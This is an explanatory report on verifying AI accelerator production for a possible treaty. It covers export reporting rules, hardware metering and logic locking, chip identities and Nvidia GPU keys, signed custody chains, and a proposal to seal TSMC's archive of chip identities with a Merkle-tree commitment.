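Another US policy requires production-related data from the companies that section 743.9 leaves out. Conditions for licences to sell certain AI chips to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of shipments of the same product to customers in the United States. The exporter must also show that the sales won't take foundry capacity away from American customers. If Nvidia sold 800,000 units of a model in the United States, it could sell up to 400,000 in China. Officials would need both sales figures to check this. The figures would cover up to 1.2 million chips, but not those sold in Europe or Japan, or those still in a warehouse.

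### Turning sales reports into a production figure

The most important change would be to end the exemption for approved designers. In the invented quarter, this alone would raise the share of AI dies in the report from 2.3% to 94.6%. Companies would also fight this change hardest, since the reports would then contain the sales of Nvidia and all its main competitors. BIS can already impose reporting on approved designers, but it reserved that power for cases where a company poses a risk, and a general count of chips would include companies that had done nothing wrong.

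Foundries would then have to report production as well as sales. For each product, they would give the number of wafers started, finished and scrapped, the number of good dies, and the stock at the beginning and end of the quarter. A treaty would also have to define a good die and cover large advanced dies regardless of the use customers state.

Verifiers want to check a foundry's production figures, but companies want to keep their yields secret. If a foundry reports both finished wafers and good dies, any reader can calculate the yield. Reporting only good dies avoids this, but then inspectors can't check the die count against the wafer count. One compromise would be to let inspectors see the wafer figures at the factory and take away only the total. Cryptographic methods might achieve something similar without a visit.

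Reports would also need identity numbers so that inspectors could trace an accelerator in a data centre to its entry. Lot and wafer numbers alone would expose many false entries. Companies might accept hashed numbers more readily than plain ones.

Section 743.9 applies only to foundries. BIS receives no matching reports from packagers and memory makers, so it can't compare the numbers of dies, memory stacks and packages. A foundry that reports falsely to BIS risks a penalty, which is a real deterrent for a company like TSMC that depends on American equipment, but the deterrent is weaker if nobody checks the report against another company's records.

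Even if all this changed, the opening count of accelerators made before the quarterly reports began would still have to come from old company records or outside estimates. The first report covered sales from January 2025, and US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years.

Finally, the reports go to the US government, so a treaty would have to give Chinese officials or a neutral inspectorate a way to check the figures at the source. The United States would need the same access in China. SMIC does not report the dies it makes for Huawei to BIS, and changing American reporting rules would not give the US government a reliable count of them unless China agreed to let someone see SMIC's records.

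## How chip designers detect overproduction and copied chip identities

Like governments, companies that design chips but own no factory have to trust a foundry's account of what it made. The designer pays for a certain number of dies, but a dishonest foundry could run extra wafers with the same masks, the patterned plates that print the circuit, and sell those dies itself. Engineers call this overproduction. The foundry or the packager could also sell dies that it had reported as failures. Some proposed defences would give the designer its own count of working chips, which a verifier could compare with the factory's.

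An extra chip is hard to recognise. Pirated chips "are exactly the same as normal chips", Igor Markov, who helped to invent one of the defences, told TechNewsWorld in 2008. A dishonest foundry can also hide extra chips by understating the yield, because the foundry itself decides or predicts that figure, according to *Hardware Metering* (2018), a set of University of Florida lecture slides. Suppose the foundry in the invented example reports 908 good dies instead of 1,008 and keeps the other 100. The reported yield falls from 70% to 63%, and the designer can't tell whether the missing dies were stolen or defective.

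### Locks that only the designer can open

Hardware metering methods let a designer keep count of its chips after handing over the design. In passive metering, each chip has a unique identity, and the designer checks chips on the market for unregistered or repeated identities. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) rates passive metering as protection against a dishonest test company or customer, but not against the foundry. Active metering makes a chip useless until the designer activates it.

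In 2008, Roy, Koushanfar and Markov published an influential active scheme called EPIC (Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits). The designer adds extra logic gates at random places in the circuit, and each gate needs one bit of a secret key. An XOR gate, for example, passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. With the wrong key, the chip produces incorrect results. A chip with 128 such gates has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, far too many to try.

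When the foundry first switches a chip on, the chip generates a random pair of keys, keeps the private one and outputs the public one. The foundry sends the public key to the designer, who uses it to encrypt the secret bits and signs the result. Only the chip with the matching private key can decrypt this message. Each activation therefore works on only one chip, and the designer can count the requests.

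If the foundry in the example secretly finished wafer 12, it would have 60 extra dies, which would stay locked until activated. To activate all its dies, it would have to request 1,500 activations, although its records show only 24 finished wafers with 1,440 dies.

EPIC does not stop a factory from reporting good chips as failures. Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014) point out in *CSST* that factories have to unlock chips before testing them, so a factory can falsely claim a low yield and ask for more keys. In the example, the foundry would activate all 1,440 dies, report 908 as good and keep another 100 working dies that the designer had unlocked. The designer's count of unlocked dies would be only an upper limit, 43% above the true number of good dies. EPIC also uses the same secret bits in every chip of a design, so a single leak could unlock them all.

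### Testing chips while they are still locked

Secure Split-Test closes this gap by letting the designer decide which chips have passed. Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor (2013), in *Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly*, proposed the original version, in which the foundry had to exchange messages with the designer about every die and wait for a reply before testing it. For the invented lot, that would mean 1,440 interruptions. The version by Rahman and colleagues needs only one exchange at each stage:

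1. Each die generates a random number, stores it permanently and outputs it in an encrypted form that only the designer can read.
2. The foundry tests the locked dies. Each die scrambles its results with its own random number, so the foundry can't tell a pass from a failure.
3. The foundry sends the designer the scrambled results, the encrypted random numbers and the dies' ECIDs.
4. The designer works out what a good die with each random number should have produced, and tells the foundry which dies match.
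5. The packager tests the dies again after packaging. The designer supplies a new random number for this test, so that the packager can't simply resend the foundry's results.
6. The designer sends a separate key for each chip that passes.

In the invented example, 490 of the 504 packages pass, so the designer would issue keys for 980 dies. To hide 50 working accelerators among the failures, the packager would have to send false results for them, but the designer would then withhold their keys and the accelerators wouldn't work. Rejected dies that are good enough for a slower product would also stay locked unless the designer chose to sell them.

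### The evidence, and the few products

The evidence for Secure Split-Test comes from simulations of 40 chips for each of two standard test circuits. Rahman and colleagues measured what share of the bits in the scrambled results differed from the true ones. The ideal share is 50%, because at 0% or 100% the foundry could easily recover the true results. For the larger circuit, with 25 scrambling gates, the original version reached 36% and the new one 49%. The extra circuits would take up at most about 1.6% of the area of a design with 10 million gates. These results are encouraging, but they don't justify the paper's conclusion that the method prevents piracy "completely".

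*Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found serious weaknesses in most published locking schemes. The added gates can leave traces in the structure of the circuit, and machine learning is good at finding them, so an attacker doesn't need to try every key. One such attack recovered the key bits of several leading schemes with up to 100% accuracy.

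Karn and colleagues propose encrypting the logic instead of adding gates to it, and their method resisted attacks better than earlier ones. They tested it only against attackers who have the locked design but no working chip. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) treats attackers who also have a working chip as a separate case, since they can feed it inputs and study its outputs. A government that wanted to unlock AI accelerators would surely have a working chip, because it could buy one.

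The published tests also use small circuits. *SCONE* (Han, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tests its locking method on a processor with 16,000 gates, which is about 64,000 transistors at roughly four per gate. A package at the 30-billion-transistor limit in the US foundry rule has nearly half a million times as many.

Commercial use is rare. The German company HENSOLDT Cyber (2020) announced that it had produced the MiG-V, a small processor for internet-connected devices, with this kind of protection. The company wanted to stop a factory from tampering with the design, not to count chips. An author biography at the bookseller Akademibokhandeln mentions the first logic-locked processor core of its type on the market, which is probably the MiG-V. As of December 2026, no company appears to have announced an AI accelerator with a metering lock. Nvidia has little reason to pay for such a lock, because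 TSMC would be foolish to risk Nvidia's business for a few hundred stolen dies.

### Factories that must account for every reject

Makers of chips for bank cards and passports worry about missing chips and rely mainly on guarded factories and audits. *Site Security Target for ASE ChungLi Lite* (Hsu, 2022) sets out a rule called "Zero-Balance" that the packager ASE follows at a plant in Taiwan. ASE traces every device, working or defective, until shipping or destroying it. Each handover needs either an automatic check or confirmation by two employees. UTAC's *Public Site Security Target* (2021) describes a similar practice, "Zero Balancing", at a plant in Indonesia.

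Foundries also undergo such audits. By June 2021, TSMC had certification for four of its large wafer factories and two of its packaging and testing plants, including how they stored, shipped and scrapped wafers. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2026), has certified GlobalFoundries' Dresden factory until June 2028.

A treaty requiring factories to trace each reject until someone destroys it would therefore extend a practice they already follow for other products. The tracing would directly address the false scrap entries and false test failures that are hard to find in ordinary records. However, the audits depend on the company being honest. ASE's list of threats includes burglars, hackers, careless trainees and an employee who takes a bribe, but not managers who want to hide chips. If those managers ordered it, both employees at a handover could confirm a false entry.

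### Identities that a factory can't copy

Reading chips' identities exposes unrecorded chips only if the factory can't give an extra chip the identity of a recorded one. Semiconductor Engineering warns that manufacturers' simple identifiers, including electronic chip IDs (ECIDs), can be duplicated. A dishonest factory could write the same lot, wafer and position into two chips.

Copied identity numbers make unrecorded chips much harder to find by sampling. Suppose a factory makes a million recorded accelerators and 10,000 unrecorded ones, and inspectors have access to all of them. If the unrecorded accelerators have new numbers, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one that isn't in the factory's records. If they have copied numbers, each one looks genuine on its own, so the inspectors have to find two accelerators with the same number. For the same 95% chance, they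 would need a sample of about 17,500.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) prevents this by using tiny, uncontrollable differences between chips. When a chip powers up, for example, each cell of its built-in memory settles at 0 or 1, and most cells settle the same way every time. The pattern differs from chip to chip, even between neighbours on the same wafer. A factory can't choose the pattern, so it can't give two chips the same one. The chip corrects for the few unstable cells and turns the pattern into a number or a secret key.

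PUFs have long been practical. Reed Hinkel of the chip design company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that his company's version had worked on every standard process from 350 nanometres down and was ready for 2 nanometres. The magazine notes that PUF-based identities are still too costly for many small devices, but the cost would hardly matter in an accelerator.

A chip can also carry a private key with a certificate, a statement signed by the manufacturer that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device. An inspector checks the chip by sending it a random number to sign, then verifying the signature with the public key in the certificate. A chip that only repeats an old answer fails, because the random number is new each time.

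| Identity | Could a factory make two alike? | What an inspector needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ECID | Yes, by writing the same number twice | A list of the numbers issued |
| PUF | Practically impossible | A list of patterns or public keys, made when the chips were new |
| Private key with certificate | Yes, if someone has a copy of the private key | The manufacturer's public key |

None of the three makes a record complete, because inspectors still have to find a chip that is missing from the list.

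### The keys in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs

Nvidia already gives its data-centre GPUs a private key, so that cloud customers can check that their data is on a genuine device. Each H100 has its own key in its fuses, and Nvidia's certificate authority issues a certificate for the matching public key, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that SEC2, a security processor inside the GPU, uses the key to sign reports on the device's condition. No other part of the chip can read the key.

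Nvidia has published little about how this works inside the GPU, so Gu and colleagues inferred it from patents and intercepted messages between the software and the hardware. The key's origin matters most for counting chips. If a machine in the factory generates the key and writes it to the fuses, whoever controls the machine could write the same key into two GPUs. A key that the chip generates itself would be safer.

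An attacker might also steal a private key from a finished chip. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that involve opening the chip's package, because these are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. But a government could accept losing many chips to get one key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key from a chip that reports its own location could fake that location, and they doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against states.

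Nvidia's certificates may still provide the best existing count of its recent GPUs besides the factories' own records. NVIDIA (2026) describes the chain of certificates for its network switch trays. A root authority certifies an authority at headquarters, which certifies authorities for each manufacturing facility, and these certify the devices. If Nvidia certifies GPUs the same way, the number of certificates from each facility would show how many GPUs received an identity there. The count would be slightly too high if GPUs got their certificates before the final test. It could be too low if a facility can issue certificates without reporting them to headquarters.

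Outsiders can't yet use certificates to count Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia runs a public web service that provides its certificates, which is enough for an inspector to check a GPU in hand. Counting them would require the full list of certificates issued, which would reveal Nvidia's production volumes.

A certificate also doesn't stop an unregistered GPU from working. A customer who doesn't ask for proof of identity, such as the operator of a secret data centre, can still train AI models on it. In this respect, identities are much weaker than EPIC's locks.

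### Signed custody chains

Signatures can also protect the records that follow a chip from one company to the next. Zhang and Guin proposed such a system in 2019 to guard against dealers who sell used chips as new. Semiconductor Engineering describes certificates for the wafer, the package, the circuit board and the finished system.

For package 317 in the invented example, the foundry would sign a certificate for wafer 7 that lists the identities of its good dies. The packager would check the dies and the certificate, then sign a new one stating that package 317 contains two of those dies and eight named memory stacks. The designer would sign for the package on arrival, and the server maker would add the package to a server's certificate. If a dealer tried to insert a stolen package with a false history, the packager's signature would be missing.

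The chain of signed certificates is good evidence of authenticity, because a company can't change its entry later without invalidating the signature, and can't easily deny having made it. The chain also reveals some omissions. If the foundry signs for 1,008 dies and the packager's certificates account for only 980, somebody has to explain the other 28. But if the foundry never issues a certificate for a wafer, and the packager uses its dies in packages without certificates, the chain shows no gap. A signed statement can also be false. For example, Sophgo could have signed for its dies from TSMC under its own name.

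Most of the industry has not yet built such chains. John Carulli of Advantest told Semiconductor Engineering that technology was not the obstacle, at least for digital chips, but the magazine expects the change to need investment and much more coordination between companies. Samuel, in *Why Does Every Chiplet Supply Chain Need a Chain of Custody?* (August 2026), still treated the trustworthiness of each die in an AI package as an open question. According to SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026), Prabhu Jayanna of the chip designer AMD has argued for combining traceability and cryptography with outside audits. Of these measures, only the audits could find a wafer without a certificate.

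### When one government directs both designer and factory

Metering works because the designer and the factory have opposite interests. Nvidia loses money if TSMC sells extra GPUs, so Nvidia would have no reason to activate them or to leave them off its list. That list would be a useful fourth record alongside those of the foundry, the memory maker and the packager.

This conflict of interest disappears if a government wants the extra chips and can give orders to both companies. If the Chinese government told SMIC to make 100,000 unrecorded Ascends and told Huawei to activate them, even a perfect lock would not keep the chips from being used. The two companies' counts would still match, because both would leave out the extra chips. Chinese officials could suspect the same of Nvidia and TSMC.

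A front company causes a similar problem. Sophgo, for example, was the designer on paper, so it would have held the keys and could have activated every die for Huawei.

### An activation key in outside hands

The count could become independent again if an organization outside the government's control, such as an international agency, held a second signing key. Each chip would unlock only after checking both the designer's signature and the agency's. With Secure Split-Test, the agency would also need to see the test results, or it would have to trust the designer about which chips to activate.

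In the invented example, the agency would activate the dies in 490 packages. To use the 50 hidden packages, someone would have to request another 50 activations, and the agency would count them. The agency would not need to know the customers or the factory's process, but it would see production volumes, which designers guard closely, almost daily.

A government with its own designer and foundry could avoid the lock by making a second set of masks without it. Rahman and colleagues thought it would be prohibitively expensive for a foundry to reroute the circuits around its customer's lock. The customer could make chips without the lock much more easily, because it has the design from before the lock was added. Scher and Thiergart note that location reporting is useful only if someone makes sure that the manufactured chips contain it, and the same applies to the lock. Inspectors would have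 to watch the masks and wafers inside the factory, and once there, they could count the wafers directly.

Outside activation is therefore most useful when the suspected government doesn't control the designer. If Nvidia put the lock into its GPUs, a foundry could not make extra working ones for its own government without breaking or removing the lock. For Huawei's chips from SMIC, the lock would add little to an inspection of the factory. It would also not affect the millions of accelerators already in use without one.

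Any country that bought the locked chips would have to trust the agency. A chip that needs a foreign agency's permission to start may look as if it has a "kill switch", a hidden function that lets an outsider disable it, even though HENSOLDT Cyber advertised its locked processor as protection against kill switches. If chips had to renew their permission every month, the agency, or a hacker with its key, could shut down a country's data centres. Counting production requires only one permanent activation. Buyers would still have to make sure the lock had no other function, which is hard to prove for a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

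The agency would also become a bottleneck. A designer that ships three million accelerators a year needs about 8,200 activations a day. If a technical fault or a political dispute stopped the agency's work for a week, about 57,500 accelerators, worth $1.7 billion at $30,000 each, would be waiting in warehouses.

To keep production going, the agency could leave a sealed device at the packaging plant that can activate a fixed number of chips without contacting the agency. But a government could seize the device and use it to activate chips it wanted to hide. A one-week reserve would allow up to 57,500 secret accelerators, though the agency would know the limit and would notice that the device was gone.

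## A proposal to seal TSMC's archive of chip identities

Naci Cankaya has proposed a method that, unlike an activation lock, needs no new hardware and would cover accelerators already in use. TSMC would calculate a short value, which cryptographers call a commitment, from its whole archive of chip identities and publish only that value. If TSMC later opened the archive to inspectors, they could repeat the calculation and would get a different result if anyone had changed an entry.

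Cankaya made the proposal in a blog post that probably dates from the winter of 2025–26, since it treats a US smuggling case of December 2025 as recent news. One reader left an approving comment, but neither TSMC nor any government appears to have responded publicly.

### The tampering that Cankaya fears

In the smuggling case, US authorities shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs to China. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 GPUs. Cankaya fears that an insider at TSMC could help such a network by altering or deleting the records of the smuggled chips. The post notes that Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025, some of them current or former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about the 2-nanometre process. Investigators found they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential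 images on company screens.

This is weak evidence for the danger, because photographing a screen takes much less access than rewriting a production database. In a smuggling case, investigators could normally use TSMC's archive to trace a seized H100 only as far as Nvidia, and they would need the records of later sales to find the smuggler.

Cankaya also worries about secret data centres. To find them, governments would need a complete list of AI chips, one that both the United States and China could believe. If the two countries negotiated in 2030 and TSMC produced its list only then, Chinese officials could suspect that Washington had made TSMC edit it. If TSMC had sealed the list in 2026, they could doubt it only by suspecting edits made before anyone was negotiating.

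A seal reveals tampering but can't undo it. If an employee deleted the records of 20 lots, TSMC could not recover them from the published value. It would need a backup, and it could use the value to check which copy matched the sealed archive.

### A tree of four chips

The calculation uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same data always give the same value, a small change in the data gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the value to the data. In a Merkle tree, a computer hashes every entry, then hashes neighbouring values together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value is left. TSMC would publish only this last value, called the root.

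A toy version with three-digit numbers shows how it works. Take four dies from the invented lot and write the wafer and position of each as one number, so that wafer 7, position (4, 3) becomes 743. To hash an entry, multiply it by 37 and keep the last three digits. To hash a pair, multiply the left value by 7 and the right value by 9, add the results and again keep the last three digits. Someone then changes die C's entry from 826 to 827, which moves it by one position on its wafer:

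| | Original archive | Altered archive |
|---|---|---|
| Die A (743) | 491 | 491 |
| Die B (753) | 861 | 861 |
| Die C (826, altered to 827) | 562 | 599 |
| Die D (914) | 818 | 818 |
| A and B | 186 | 186 |
| C and D | 296 | 555 |
| Root | 966 | 297 |

Anyone who had written down 966 would know that the archive had changed. A forger could easily defeat this toy version by making two changes that cancel out. Real hash functions typically produce 256-bit values and have no such shortcut.

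TSMC can also prove that one chip is in the archive without revealing the other entries. For die C, it gives an inspector the entry, 826, along with the values 818 for die D and 186 for the pair A and B. The inspector calculates 562 from the entry, combines that with 818 to get 296, combines 296 with 186 to get 966, and compares the result with the published root.

Each doubling of the archive adds only one hash value to the proof. An archive of 10 million chips would need a tree with 24 levels of pairing, because 23 levels have room for only about 8.4 million entries, while 24 have room for about 16.8 million. TSMC would therefore have to supply 24 hash values of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes in total.

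### What a working version needs

Cankaya proposes that TSMC build the tree and publish a new root whenever it adds a batch of chips, without revealing the batch's size. A working version would need further precautions.

The first problem is that chip identities are easy to guess. The Tegra format allows about 60.5 million lot codes. With 25 wafers per lot and 60 positions per wafer, that makes about 91 billion possible identities. A single modern graphics card can try a billion a second, so it could try them all in about a minute and a half. An inspector who checked die C would receive die D's hash value and could find die D's identity this way. After enough checks, the inspector would know which positions on each wafer had entries, and if the archive listed only good dies, that would reveal the yield.

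TSMC can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it. It stores the salts with the entries and reveals a salt only when it opens the entry. An outsider would then have to guess the salt as well, which is infeasible. But if TSMC loses a salt, it can't prove what the entry contained. An agreement would have to treat a lost salt as seriously as a missing entry, or a company could avoid any awkward question by claiming to have lost the salt.

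TSMC must also only add to the archive, never change or delete old records. Since the root changes with every batch, an insider could delete an old lot just before TSMC added new chips, and outsiders would see nothing unusual in the new root. Cankaya's proposal is modeled on Certificate Transparency, a system for logging the certificates that prove a website's identity, which has a method for detecting such tampering. In the toy version, suppose TSMC adds four more dies, whose own tree has the root 412. The new root is 7 × 966 + 9 × 412 = 10,470, or 470 after dropping the first digits. Someone who kept the old root needs only the number 412 to check this. If TSMC had altered die C before adding the batch, the new root would be 787 and the check would fail. Batches of uneven size need longer proofs, but even for millions of chips these contain only a few dozen values.

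To correct a mistake, TSMC would then have to add a second entry that referred to the first instead of overwriting it. Inspectors would eventually see both.

Certificate Transparency has logged more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013, according to Cankaya, so an archive of AI chips would not be too large. But Certificate Transparency has two safeguards that the proposal lacks. Its logs are public, so website owners can search them for certificates they never requested, while nobody outside TSMC could search TSMC's archive. Google's Chrome browser also requires certificates to be logged, which gives issuers a strong reason to log every one, whereas an accelerator missing from TSMC's archive would work as well as any other.

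TSMC could keep two different archives and send the root of one to Washington and the root of the other to Beijing. The two governments could prevent this by comparing the roots they receive, or TSMC could print its roots in a newspaper.

Finally, the timing and size of the batches can reveal production volumes. If TSMC published a root for every lot, competitors could count the roots to learn how many lots it had made. Publishing on a fixed schedule, such as one root a month, avoids this. The length of the proofs also reveals the archive's approximate size, since a proof with 24 values indicates between 8.4 million and 16.8 million entries. TSMC could fill the tree with blank entries up to a fixed size of about a billion, so that every proof had 30 values. It would have to mark each of these entries as blank, or it could later pass one off as a chip.

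These precautions also hide the production total that a chip balance needs. Inspectors would have to see the whole archive to learn that total, or TSMC would have to prove it in some other way. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine such proofs with commitments to track warheads. A foundry could in principle use the same tools to prove how many good dies its sealed archive listed for a given year.

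### A sealed declaration for North Korea

Arms control researchers worked on this kind of problem well before Cankaya. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) looked for ways to get governments to commit early to a warhead count that most of them don't want to declare. Two years later, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten applied the idea to North Korea.

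The United States had asked North Korea for a full list of its nuclear sites and weapons. If the talks had failed, the American air force could have used the list to choose what to bomb. With the escrow, North Korea would commit to the complete list at the start, possibly before negotiations, but reveal it one site at a time as the talks progressed.

The design lays a grid over a map of North Korea, with one point for every minute of latitude and longitude, or 151,200 points in all. An 18-digit binary number made from each point's coordinates gives the path to its own place in a Merkle tree. North Korea would fill in an entry for every point, although only 100 to 200 of them would contain a site. It could then prove whether or not it had declared a site at a particular point.

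The outer layer of each entry gives a facility's type, coordinates and status, along with the hash of an inner layer that lists warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer layer months before the inner one. Each entry also contains two random numbers. North Korea chooses one, which prevents others from guessing the entry's contents. An outside party supplies the other, which shows that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it.

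The escrow is most useful when American intelligence suspects a site that North Korea has not revealed. The United States would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether its sealed list included them. If the site was listed, both sides could wait for a later inspection; otherwise, North Korea would have to admit inspectors to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk would give North Korea a reason to make its list complete, since it would have to decide what to leave out before knowing what the Americans had seen.

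A foundry could borrow much of this. Its archive would have an entry for every die position on every wafer it started, so the invented lot would have 1,500 entries, for 1,008 good dies, 432 failed ones and 60 on the scrapped wafer 12. If an inspector found a die from wafer 12 in a data centre and asked the foundry to open its entry, the foundry would have to reveal that the die was recorded as scrapped, because it could no longer change the entry. The outer layer of each entry might give only the model and the quarter, with the customer's name sealed in an inner layer until an investigation required it. If the customer's name had been sealed in 2023, for instance, nobody could later have rewritten the record of who ordered the Sophgo dies.

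Cankaya doesn't discuss SMIC, but TSMC's archive alone would leave out the accelerators whose dies China makes itself. China could seal SMIC's archive in the same way without revealing its yields. The two sides could then open their archives one year at a time, each waiting for the other before opening the next.

However, chips are harder to challenge than nuclear sites. A reactor stays in place and satellites can photograph it, so the United States can ask about a site it has never visited. Inspectors usually need to have a chip in hand to learn its identity, and they need that identity to ask about it.

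The hash function could also become insecure over the decades that such an archive has to last. Researchers have already produced two different PDFs with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. A foundry that planned to cheat could use such a weakness to prepare two archives with the same root and decide later which one to show. With a sound 256-bit function, that would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several functions, so that the seal stays secure as long as one of them does.

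### Checking chips against the archive

At the start of an inspection, a data centre's operator would seal a list of where each accelerator is. A public random number, drawn only after the list was sealed, would determine which accelerators to check, so the operator could not move suspicious ones beforehand. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests a similar draw for missile silos. A state that had limited its missiles would use cryptographically protected declarations, and public random numbers would determine which silos it had to show were empty.

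The inspectors would read the ECID of each chosen chip and ask TSMC for the entry, the salt and the 24 hash values. The proofs for 300 chips would total about 230 kilobytes. If TSMC couldn't provide a valid proof for a chip, the inspectors would know that it was missing from the sealed archive.

If a share *m* of the chips within reach is missing from the archive, the probability that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

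1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

For *m* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The required sample depends mostly on the missing share and hardly at all on the size of the stock:

| Share missing from the archive | Chips to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Cankaya's working paper about monitoring data centres, explains why such odds can be good enough. A government that wants to keep its cheating secret fails the first time somebody catches it, whereas an open enemy can keep attacking. The government will be deterred if the probability of detection times the harm it would suffer if caught is greater than what it expects to gain. Even a 95% chance of being caught may not deter a government that thinks a secret AI project could decide a war.

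False alarms are likely too. If an honest archive lacked one chip in a thousand because of clerical errors, a sample of 300 chips would include at least one with no record about 26% of the time. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that an agreement can fail if cheaters pass off their cheating as a malfunction or if inspectors treat every fault as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to find out in advance how often innocent errors occur, and to agree on steps for investigating each mismatch. TSMC and the inspectors could measure the error rate in a trial on a few thousand accelerators that nobody had any reason to hide.

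Cankaya argues that the operator of a data centre would find it very hard to change a chip's identity number, because the number is stored in fuses that can be blown but not restored. The operator could turn wafer 5 (000101 in binary) into wafer 7 (000111) by blowing one more fuse, but could not turn 7 back into 5. To write any number they liked, they would have to open the package and rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam, and a laboratory might find traces of acid afterwards. Cankaya reports finding no published work that demonstrates this test on altered chips. It would be much easier to damage the number until nobody could read it, so inspectors would have to count unreadable chips as missing. These safeguards would not help if the factory itself had given an unrecorded chip a copied number.

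Sampling can't test chips in a secret data centre. If TSMC opens the archive, though, inspectors can also look for chips that are on the list but nowhere to be found. Suppose it contains dies for 3 million accelerators, inspectors locate 2.85 million and owners prove that they have destroyed 50,000. The other 100,000 are somewhere else, and inspectors know their identities without having seen one of them. Cankaya hopes for exactly this kind of account, with a record of who last had each missing chip. Smuggled Nvidia GPUs would show up in it, because TSMC recorded them normally when it made them. The remaining gap is in the bottom right of this table:

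| | In a known data centre | In a secret data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Chip in the archive | The proof matches | Inspectors know that it is missing |
| Chip left out of the archive | A random sample may find it | Neither method finds it |

### A sealed record can still be false

A seal is evidence that nobody has altered an entry since a certain date, but not that the entry was true on that date or that TSMC recorded every chip. On the four tests, sealing the archive would solve most of the authenticity problem and part of the disclosure problem, but would do little for accuracy or completeness.

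Press reports about Samsung in February 2022 illustrate the problem. According to SamMobile (2022), Samsung was investigating whether current and former foundry executives had falsified reports on 5- and 4-nanometre yields, and where the money for improving those yields had gone. TechPowerUp's *Samsung Employees Being Investigated for "Fabricating" Yields* (2022) also included the 3-nanometre process. Samsung replied that it carried out such management reviews regularly and could give no further details.

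These reports don't establish that anyone falsified a figure, and they are not independent of one another. Wccftech's *Samsung Investigating Fraudulent 4nm Advanced Chip Technology Yields* attributes its account to a single Korean publication, and SemiAnalysis' *Samsung Electronics Cultural Issues* also presents the matter as allegations in the Korean media. But even the suspicion suggests that a foundry's top managers could not take their subordinates' yield figures for granted. If the figures were false, publishing a root at the time would have preserved them unchanged, and the managers who approved it might have believed them.

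A Korean article reposted in SemiWiki's *Samsung investigating fraudulent 4nm advanced chip technology yields* quotes a Samsung official who doubted the reported yields because deliveries were struggling to keep up with orders. A chip balance also checks reported figures against a separate source when it compares a packager's stock with a memory maker's deliveries.

The Samsung allegations concern overstated yields, whereas a foundry that wanted to hide chips would understate them. Overstated yields would still distort a chip balance. If the hypothetical foundry claimed a yield of 70% on its 1,440 tested dies but achieved only 35%, an inspector who relied on the claim would count 1,008 good dies instead of 504. An archive of individual chips is harder to inflate than a yield report, because the foundry would have to invent identities for 504 dies that no packager received. Leaving chips out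 of the archive is easier, because nobody expects to receive a chip that has no record.

### Past chips and future chips

In a footnote, Cankaya considers whether the first sealed archive might already be fraudulent, and calls the idea "somewhat contrived". For that to happen, someone would have had to make secret chips before governments really wanted them, and to pressure TSMC without outsiders or potential whistleblowers noticing.

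For chips already made, this is a good argument. Hardly anyone in 2021 expected a treaty that would count accelerators, so TSMC had little reason to leave any out of its records. Huawei did have a reason to hide its orders, but it apparently used a front company and didn't alter the factory's count. If TSMC sealed its old records soon and unsealed them later, the opening stock in a chip balance could be based partly on a list of real chips instead of a sum of yearly estimates.

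But TSMC's motives have already changed in the case of Sophgo, over which it has faced an investigation since October 2024. A seal made now would cover the Sophgo entries only as they stand now. There is no sign that TSMC has altered them, and the US authorities have documents they could compare with the archive. Each year without a seal adds more entries that someone may have had a reason to change before they are sealed.

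The argument fails for future production because it depends on nobody having a motive to hide chips. Once governments started to negotiate limits on chips, each would have a reason to build up a hidden stock. A foundry could help without breaking any cryptography by leaving some lots out of the archive before calculating the root.

To hide 100,000 good dies, enough for 50,000 accelerators with two dies each, the invented foundry would need about 2,400 wafers, or 95 lots. That is about 0.6% of the roughly 400,000 wafers TSMC makes each quarter on its 3-nanometre process alone. Many employees would still handle the hidden wafers, and Cankaya's point about whistleblowers has some force in Taiwan, which has a free press, but much less in China, where the government could punish anyone who talked.

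In the later working paper, Cankaya makes the much more pessimistic assumption that the inspected party may be a government conspiring with all of its domestic companies. Simple devices inside the data centre hash the network traffic as it passes and send the hashes to the inspecting side, so the inspected party doesn't decide what to seal. Both sides check the installation of the devices.

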